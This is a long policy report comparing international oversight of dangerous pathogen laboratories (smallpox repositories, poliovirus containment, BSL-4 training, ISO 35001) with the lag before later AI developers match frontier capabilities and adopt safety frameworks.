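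In 1976 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, urged laboratories to destroy any smallpox virus they did not need. Two years later it asked all laboratories, except a few centres working with WHO, to destroy their stocks or hand them over. The first, second and last figures below come from Hammond, and the third comes from *Smallpox*, a history of the eradication campaign.

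| Date | Laboratories known to hold smallpox virus |
|---|---|
| Search that began in 1975 | 76 |
| November 1978 | 10 |
| May 1980 | 6 |
| End of 1983 | 2 |

The last two were the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose collection moved to Vector in Siberia in 1994.

Accidents helped persuade governments. In 1973 a laboratory worker in London caught smallpox, and two visitors to the hospital where she was first treated caught it and died. After the virus escaped in Birmingham in 1978, five of the eight European laboratories that still had it gave it up by the end of 1979.

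The smallpox virus had also lost most of its use, since there were no more patients to diagnose. A laboratory that did not want to destroy its collection could send it to one of WHO's centres. Keeping the virus was becoming more expensive because WHO began recommending maximum containment for smallpox work in 1977. Researchers then learned to copy the virus's DNA in harmless fragments, which answered the South African health ministry's objections to giving up the virus, the last that remained.

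Seventy-four laboratories closed their exposure gap by giving up the virus. The two that kept it stopped research on live samples for more than three years while they built and tested new containment laboratories. This is one of the few cases in which dangerous work was paused until the safeguards were ready.

The search for smallpox virus stocks relied on laboratories knowing what they had and admitting it. Some found the virus after telling WHO in good faith that they had none, and forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. In 2014, almost 40 years after the search began, staff found vials of the virus on a US government campus.

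The Assembly has been less successful with the last two collections. According to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*, it recommended destroying them on 30 June 1999, but this did not happen, and in 2011 it postponed the question again. Hammond blames the United States and Russia for refusing to agree on a date. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records that in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, with a review due by 2029. International pressure therefore worked on laboratories that had little use for the virus, but not on two powerful states that wanted to keep it.

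### What the smallpox inspectors do

A 2007 Assembly resolution requires WHO to inspect both repositories every two years and publish the reports, with sensitive details removed. Inspections have often been late, according to the dates in WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. Between 2009 and 2026, inspections of the CDC were almost two and a half years apart on average, and those of Vector were slightly further apart. Vector once went more than four and a half years without an inspection, from February 2019 to October 2023, probably in large part because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

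The visits lead to repairs. In 2015 inspectors noted that the connectors between air hoses and protective suits at the CDC had repeatedly trapped workers' gloves. When inspectors returned in 2017, the CDC was replacing the connectors, according to WHO (2018). The inspectors closed that finding but left another open because trainers were not consistently signing training records. They also asked for proof that the CDC's method of fumigating its isolation hospital worked, but did not receive it.

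Inspectors grade each fault from 1, where an improvement is advisable, to 3, where the laboratory must act immediately. They found no grade 3 faults at the CDC in 2017, and WHO reported none in 2026. After both visits, WHO asked for a plan to deal with the less serious faults.

The main weakness of the inspections is that they usually take place while the laboratory is closed for maintenance. Inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus, but they do not see anyone at work. In 2017 they watched archived video of staff moving material instead. Two people from Vector attended as observers, which let the repositories learn from each other and check that WHO treated them equally.

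The WHO inspections also cover only the smallpox virus. The CDC's anthrax and bird flu failures in 2014 happened between WHO's 2012 and 2015 visits, in laboratories that the inspectors had no mandate to examine.

WHO must also approve any study that uses live smallpox virus before it starts, and scientists must first submit the study to an advisory committee, according to *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?*.

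### Poliovirus is harder to give up

Vaccine makers and researchers still need poliovirus, so asking every laboratory to destroy it would be unrealistic. One of the three wild types also still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* explains that the containment plan, first published in 1999, calls for countries to identify laboratories that hold the virus and make them keep it under high containment, as the smallpox programme did.

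Governments decide which facilities need to keep poliovirus. Each facility then works towards a full containment certificate, usually after getting a certificate of participation and an interim certificate. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), an international partnership that includes WHO, publishes their progress. GPEI's *Containment progress table* (2025) listed 71 facilities in September 2025, only two of them fully certified. By August 2026, ten of 70 facilities were fully certified, according to GPEI's *Global CCS Implementation* (2026).

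All of them are supposed to have full certificates by the end of 2026, according to GPEI's *Three facilities holding poliovirus achieve full containment certification*. Most will almost certainly miss that deadline, since 60 still had none with less than five months to go. Under an earlier timetable, every facility was expected to have at least an interim certificate by April 2021. Even so, the increase from two to ten in 11 months suggests that the current deadline has had some effect.

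The delay matters because poliovirus does escape. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a 2014 release from a Belgian vaccine plant into wastewater. In 2022 a Dutch laboratory worker was infected without showing symptoms, and the infection was discovered only because scientists were testing wastewater for the virus. Williams, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in the World Bank chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, recommend wider use of such monitoring. It could also encourage laboratories to report accidents promptly, because they would expect the accidents to be discovered anyway.

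Even a complete set of certificates would cover only the facilities that governments know about. Other laboratories may unknowingly hold poliovirus in old patient samples, and Britain went about 20 years without a national survey to look for such laboratories.

### Learning BSL-4 work from other people

People learn much of the skill of working safely in a BSL-4 laboratory from colleagues. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (Le Duc, Anderson and colleagues, 2008), written by the directors of most North American BSL-4 laboratories, describes three stages of training. A newcomer first studies the theory of containment. An experienced colleague then teaches them to use that particular laboratory, including its alarms, air hoses and protective suits. Finally, the newcomer works with live pathogens under a mentor's close supervision.

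The last stage has no fixed length. The mentor and the director judge when someone is ready to work alone, and the directors acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. Some people never satisfy them and always have to work with a more experienced partner.

This system suited a small group of scientists who knew one another, but it is hard to expand as fast as the number of laboratories has grown. A new laboratory can order suits and air filters, but it can hire an experienced mentor only if another laboratory has trained one. A laboratory that opens without enough mentors can do the work but lacks some of the safety practices that should go with it.

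Le Duc and colleagues wanted laboratories to agree on a standard document for recording a person's skills, because none existed. It would have expired after a set time. It would also have applied to only one facility, since someone who works safely in one laboratory still has to learn the alarms and equipment of the next.

### Foreign partners and donors

A country that supplies a laboratory's design can also pass on the practices for working in it. Staff for the French-designed BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan, for example, trained at the BSL-4 laboratory in Lyon. Outsiders cannot tell how well the Wuhan laboratory has kept up those practices, because no international body inspects it as WHO inspects the smallpox repositories.

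Partnerships can create new risks too. *Harmonization of Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards for High-Containment Facilities* (Maehira and Spencer, 2019) examines joint projects in poorer countries, where visiting experts may follow their home institution's safety rules while local staff follow their own. Two people at the same bench can then work in conflicting ways even though each is obeying the rules. Some visitors avoid this by bringing a mobile laboratory, but that does not give the host country a permanent one.

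Maintenance is an even bigger problem once the partners leave. Equipment from a BSL-4 laboratory counts as contaminated, so staff cannot simply send it away for repair. The host therefore needs engineers who can work inside the laboratory and the money to pay them. Garbuglia and colleagues warn that funding shortages and weak oversight may leave foreign-supported laboratories below minimum safety standards.

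How often this happens is unclear. Maehira and Spencer searched for systematic reviews and comparative policy studies of how richer and poorer countries manage high-containment laboratories, and found none. They see more promise in pairing African laboratories with accredited institutes abroad for mentoring. The mentoring can continue after the building is finished, when staff begin to need it.

Laboratories and regulators also exchange advice through networks. The Biosafety Level 4 Zoonotic Laboratory Network links organisations in Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a group for national regulators has 11 member countries. King's College London found that such groups have limited membership or lack the authority or money to require major changes. The laboratory network's five countries all have long experience of containment work, so it mainly connects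 laboratories that already have experts to ask.

### WHO's manual and ISO 35001

WHO published the first edition of its biosafety manual in 1983, and laboratories in many countries use its terms and advice. But countries still apply very different precautions to the same pathogen. Garbuglia and colleagues give the example of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, a risk group 4 pathogen. For diagnostic tests, France, Germany and Italy recommend biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Serbia and Türkiye recommend only BSL-2.

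Some of the difference may be reasonable, because staff can inactivate a sample before many of the tests.

ISO 35001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2019, covers in more detail how an institution should manage its risks. An institution that follows it identifies its risks, puts controls in place, checks whether they work and corrects those that don't. Several of its requirements would have addressed failures described earlier.

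| Earlier failure | Relevant requirement in ISO 35001 |
|---|---|
| Singapore's institute took on SARS virus without improving its training | Review all procedures and train staff before introducing a new pathogen |
| Beijing and the CDC relied on inactivation that had not worked | Prove that inactivation methods work |
| Nobody paid to replace the old drains at Pirbright | Provide enough resources and schedule maintenance |
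| The Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant | Prove that decontamination works and keep records of it |

The standard also calls for laboratories to record incidents and catch small repeated faults, such as a machine that keeps breaking down, before they lead to more serious problems. A laboratory can use the standard without certification, or pay an outside auditor to check that it complies. Certification covers how the institution manages risk. It does not establish that the building is sound or involve a detailed review of each experiment.

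Uptake of ISO 35001 remains limited. In several European countries few laboratories use it, and some of these countries have no organisation accredited to carry out the audits. Governments generally don't require certification before they authorise a laboratory, and they would find it hard to start where there are no auditors. Auditors, in turn, have little reason to enter a market where laboratories don't need certification.

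Governments also have their own licensing systems, which vary widely. Canada and the Philippines require some licences to be renewed every year and Australia every three years, while England and Germany issue permanent ones. A regulator that already inspects laboratories well may gain little from a second audit. The standard would probably help most in countries with weak inspection, but these countries are also likely to have fewer qualified auditors.

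### External evaluations and treaty declarations

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on how countries detect and report health threats. A country can invite foreign experts to conduct a Joint External Evaluation of its preparedness, including biosafety and biosecurity. Williams and colleagues found that 108 countries had public reports of these evaluations by August 2023, but more than half of the 26 countries they counted as having BSL-4 laboratories did not.

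Because the evaluations are voluntary, a government can avoid one that might embarrass it. The World Bank chapter also gives a global average of 43.6 out of 100 for biosafety and biosecurity. The table attributes this score to the external evaluations, but the source listed beneath it is countries' self-assessments. Many governments therefore seem to know they have gaps, but we can't tell from this average whether outside experts would agree with their scores.

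Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have even less effect on daily work. Between 2017 and 2021, 78 to 92 states filed one each year, at most about half of the membership. Roughly 30 states a year, or 35 to 40 percent of those that filed, made their declarations public. In 2022, nine of the 22 countries that declared BSL-4 laboratories had published the details.

Public declarations can help researchers count laboratories and reassure other governments about what those laboratories are for. But the convention has no inspectors to check the declarations against the laboratories, and a country can file on time every year without changing anything in its laboratories.

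The World Health Assembly returned to the subject in 2024 with a resolution on managing biological risks in laboratories. It urges governments to strengthen their own systems but does not bind them. More than two years later, Garbuglia and colleagues still found no consistent, binding system of international oversight.

The smallpox resolutions of the 1970s had no legal force over laboratories either. They were more effective partly because they specified one action, and WHO could keep contacting each laboratory until it complied. Compliance with a request to "strengthen" a national system is much harder to check, and a government can respond by publishing a new strategy document.

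### The proposal for an international auditor

In September 2026 Garbuglia and colleagues proposed an independent international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Specialists in biosafety, security, engineering and microbiology would examine a laboratory's building and the work done there, and check whether it has enough money for maintenance. Checking the funding might have exposed the trouble at Pirbright earlier.

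King's College London suggested a more modest version in 2023, with existing networks supporting an international system for auditing laboratories against ISO 35001. Alternatively, WHO could extend its smallpox inspections to other BSL-4 laboratories. Either would be easier to start than a new agency, but WHO and the networks would need more money and a clear mandate.

Sovereignty is probably the hardest obstacle. The United States and Russia accept smallpox inspections as part of an arrangement in which the Assembly authorises them to keep the virus, and Hammond points out that the Assembly could withdraw that permission. An auditor would have no similar leverage over a country that studies Ebola or bird flu in its own laboratory. The countries most willing to join might therefore be those that already have good oversight.

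Governments and companies also have secrets to protect. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared exposing biodefence work and commercial information. A possible compromise is to limit what inspectors see and publish, as in the smallpox inspections. In 2017 only two inspectors could enter the long-term virus store, and WHO removes sensitive details from its reports before publishing them. These limits may satisfy a public-health laboratory, but a military one may not trust the inspectors.

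The comparison with nuclear inspections also has limits. Inspectors can measure uranium and compare the amount with a country's records, but a tiny sample of a virus can grow into a large stock, so a correct inventory cannot prove that nobody has taken any. An auditor would be more useful for finding worn pipes, faulty airflow or untested inactivation methods than for proving that a country has no weapons programme.

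The cost would depend mainly on which laboratories the auditor covered. If it visited each laboratory every two years, the 51 BSL-4 laboratories working in early 2023 would require about 25 inspections a year. Adding the 55 working BSL-3+ laboratories would bring the total to 53, or about one a week. Covering all 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in the survey by Muluneh and colleagues would take more than 1,750 a year. WHO has often been late in visiting just two sites, so even the smallest of these programmes would need its own staff and a reliable budget. BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories would be the sensible place to start, because they do some of the most dangerous work and are few enough to inspect regularly.

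## How fast do frontier AI capabilities reach later developers?

Later AI developers usually match a leading model in less than a year. Most recent estimates of this capability lag (C in the exposure-gap formula) fall between two and ten months. The estimates differ largely because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

Most of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. This reasonably approximates comparing later developers with leaders, because the leading US companies keep their best models closed and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

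### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it measured how long open-weight models had taken to reach each score after a closed model did. The lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), but it varied widely. An open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, while in mid-2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model.

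In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method and found an average lag of four months. For each day since the start of the year, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked back to the last date when the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of it. An open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated resamplings of the test results. Under a stricter rule that required a higher score outright, the average rose to six months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the methods differ and four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval.

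According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and late 2025, ranging from 4 to 14 months. This lag is longer than the average for open-weight models, partly because it excludes Llama and other American open-weight models. The rule for catching up was also stricter and required a Chinese model to come within one point of the American score.

Some later developers that keep their models closed have caught up faster. In the data for May 2026, xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released less than three months earlier. Meta's Muse Spark scored within a fraction of a point of a Claude model released two months before it. The scores have wide margins of error, but a well-funded company can evidently get close to the frontier in two or three months.

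Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' scores on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
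| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The exposure-gap formula should use the lag at release, because C ends when the later developer reaches the capability. A model's distance from the frontier keeps growing after release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer took 64 days to catch up, but by 3 December 2026 the model was 93 days behind.

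### Public and private tests

Developers can train their models for public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions turn up in the training data. A later developer that does this more than the leaders will seem closer to the frontier than it is.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen and reported itself, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests. V4 Pro answered 90 percent of the questions in a public science benchmark correctly, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek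 look worst.

CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, which lets it compare models that attempted different tasks. It can then plot ability against release date and see when the frontier passed a given level. Eight months of progress gave GPT-5.5 more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

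Another comparison from 2026, covering 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. The figure for private tests may be too high. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model on cloud servers that CAISI controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

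### When has a model caught up?

An open-weight model's score often falls between those of two closed models, so researchers measuring its lag have to decide which one to count from. Suppose one closed model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 120 in May, and an open-weight model scores 110 in July. The lag is six months counting from the January model, which the open-weight model has overtaken, or two months counting from the May model, which it hasn't reached. If the frontier had risen steadily between January and May, the frontier would have passed 110 in March, for a lag of four months.

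scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this last approach of fitting a trend line, since the other two overestimate or underestimate the lag. A trend line has its own weakness, because it can hide a sudden jump by either side. Raschka's rule counts from the better model, which tends to make his lags short.

Release dates also make lags look too short. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so a lag counted from the release leaves out four months. Later developers delay releases too, but usually for less time. Moonshot AI, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model.

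### Lags in cyber capabilities

General scores are a poor guide to when a later developer will reach a particular dangerous capability. The best evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns cyberattacks, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

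AISI used short tasks and longer tests that simulate attacks on whole computer networks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On one of the longer tests, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has only a few of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

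American tests give fairly similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills matched those of a closed model released four months earlier, while its overall ability matched that of one released six months earlier. A dangerous capability can therefore reach later developers sooner than a general score suggests.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index in October 2026. That doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown since July, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. But closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI had warned that its July estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump.

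How far a later model trails the frontier can depend heavily on the skill tested. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Kimi K3 outscored all but the two newest American models on general benchmarks, and some observers concluded that China was only weeks behind. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a larger gap on 41 tests of turning a known browser flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 tests on average. Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has initial access.

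A model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release.

These results are only for cyber capabilities. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities, which would include help with biological weapons.

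### How capabilities spread

Capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because other companies can download and build on them, gaining the capability almost at once. Users also need less and less equipment to run a model of a given capability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

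Later developers also learn from published methods and from studying the leaders' products. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a leader makes an advance and rivals work out how to copy it. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. DeepSeek-R1 matched it 130 days later. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of its method, which left less for the next developer to work out. If progress comes in such cycles, the lag will be longest just after a major advance, and an average over several years won't show this.

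Training a model to a given level of capability also gets cheaper as methods improve, because it takes less computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher with about a sixth as much training computation. A developer can therefore match an older frontier model without the budget of the company that first reached that level.

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses talent as one way for companies with little computing power to compete, but the number of months a new recruit saves is hard to estimate.

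The most disputed route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Companies often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that:

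- the companies have collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024
- they used intermediaries to hide who they were and to get around bans on access from China
- distillation was the core of their development strategy and significantly shortened their development times
- the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The US agencies accept that the technique is legitimate. The dispute is about scale, concealment and breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

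Sources also disagree about how much time distillation saves. Reuters quotes a US official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model in mid-2024, and by Epoch AI's estimates Meta used more computation to train it than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. A developer with enough computing power evidently has other ways to catch up, so distillation probably matters more to companies without enough.

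The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the distillation allegations. That would make sense if the American models refused to demonstrate attacks, leaving a distiller few examples to copy. But GLM-5.2, from another accused company, was closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, so the pattern is not consistent.

### What slows the spread

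Later developers usually have much less computing power, which limits the size of the models they can train and the number of experiments they can run. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Lack of money accounts for another part. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only 105 million dollars, so it could not have matched Anthropic's spending even with unlimited access to chips. Plentiful computing power does not guarantee a short lag. Amazon is one of the world's largest providers of computing, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 days for Moonshot AI's latest model. Amazon may have had less reason to hurry, or may be keeping better models private.

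Leaders can also slow the spread by withholding their models. Rivals cannot distil a model they can't access, and it's harder for them to work out how it was made. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. It released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, which began in late November, could also slow the spread if it lasts.

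But withholding a model makes the lag harder to measure. Raschka's 175-day lag for Ergo is counted from the release of Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already at that level in April, the real lag was nearly eight months.

Later developers sometimes delay their releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders a little more time before anyone could download the model, but Z.ai already had the capability.

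### A range for C

| Estimate | Lag in months | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, 2023–2025 | 3 | Too short |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, early 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | Too short |
| Raschka, selected releases, 2024–2026 | 2–6 | Too short |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | Unclear |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 | Possibly too long |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4–7 | Slightly too long |
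| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 | Unclear |

Four to eight months is a sensible range for C. The lower end reflects the short lags on public benchmarks, and the upper end is based on CAISI's result on a mix of public and private benchmarks. Both cyber estimates fall within this range. Two months is better treated as an extreme for a very quick follower, and ten months as an extreme for skills that are hard to copy.

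In the earlier example, where the safeguard takes a year to spread, this range would leave the later developer with the capability but not the safeguard for four to eight months.

BSL-4 laboratories spread far more slowly than frontier AI capabilities. Canada, Japan and China began BSL-4 work at least 21, 37 and 40 years after the United States. Those lags are roughly 30 to 120 times as long as the AI lags. Some of the delay was by choice, especially in Japan, but China waited more than a decade even though its government wanted a laboratory and had expert help.

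The quickest legal response to the SARS lab escapes, China's 2004 rules, took seven months. A later AI developer could have caught up with the leader in that time.

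## Do later AI developers adopt safety frameworks?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by March 2025 eleven other companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. At least seven of the eleven companies took 16 to 18 months to follow Anthropic, while later developers usually match a leading model's capabilities in four to eight months. Some developers near the frontier took much longer to adopt a framework or still had none when researchers last checked.

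### From one framework to 13

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies signed later.

| Date | Companies with a framework | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic publishes the first |
| May 2024 | No count | 16 companies promise one in Seoul |
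| Start of 2025 | 5 or fewer | |
| March 2025 | 12 | Governments have just held another AI summit, in France |
| December 2025 | 12 | |
| December 2026 | At least 13 | DeepSeek publishes its policy |

The figure for the start of 2025 follows from a November 2025 update in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which found that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year to at least 12. METR's lists show that this growth came in the first three months of the year. Its updated comparison in December again listed 12 companies.

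All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so 12 of the 20 signatories kept their promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two partly complied. IBM summarised its existing rules without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

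Several of the companies without a framework are close to the frontier. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine leading developers. In early June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai did not. DeepSeek has since published one.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments? | Latest evidence |
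|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | No framework in June 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No framework in June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No framework in June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes | No framework in December 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | No | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |

Any of the five may have published one since then. Four are Chinese, but the fifth, Mistral, is French and received the lowest overall grade in the index.

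### What Chinese developers and institutes have published

Chinese companies have made promises of their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, reports that 17 companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments by early 2025. DeepSeek was missing from a second round of these commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

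The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a safety framework before the companies did. It released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reports on how the laboratory's researchers applied it.

Chinese officials have also issued guidance each year since 2024, most recently National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). This guidance is for the whole industry, so outsiders can't use it to learn when a particular company would hold back a model. Published test results don't make up for this, because there are so few of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of 857 Chinese releases had published safety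 test results.

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek puts each unreleased model into one of three tiers in each area.

| Tier | Capability in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
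|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass a safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's "red lines" |

Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek plans to test the model without the filters on its servers, since downloaded copies run without them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It will also approve online services and downloads separately.

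One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. Suppose a DeepSeek model is as good at hacking as the best open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If a rival then releases a better one, the DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and face fewer checks, though it would be just as dangerous. DeepSeek could reply that its model adds little risk once a better one is available to everyone. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. The red lines should limit this if DeepSeek keeps them fixed.

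### How much the frameworks promise

The twelve frameworks of 2025 look broadly similar. METR found that all twelve described safeguards for released models, eleven described protection against theft of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

The frameworks look much weaker when examined in detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 percent for a moderately detailed answer and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored less than a firm promise.

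The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas:

- identifying risks
- analysing them and setting limits
- treating them, through security, safeguards and monitoring
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion.

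| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% | 36 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because most companies have not adopted good practices that already exist. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. Risk analysis scores may instead be low because nobody has yet worked out how to set and measure acceptable risk for frontier AI.

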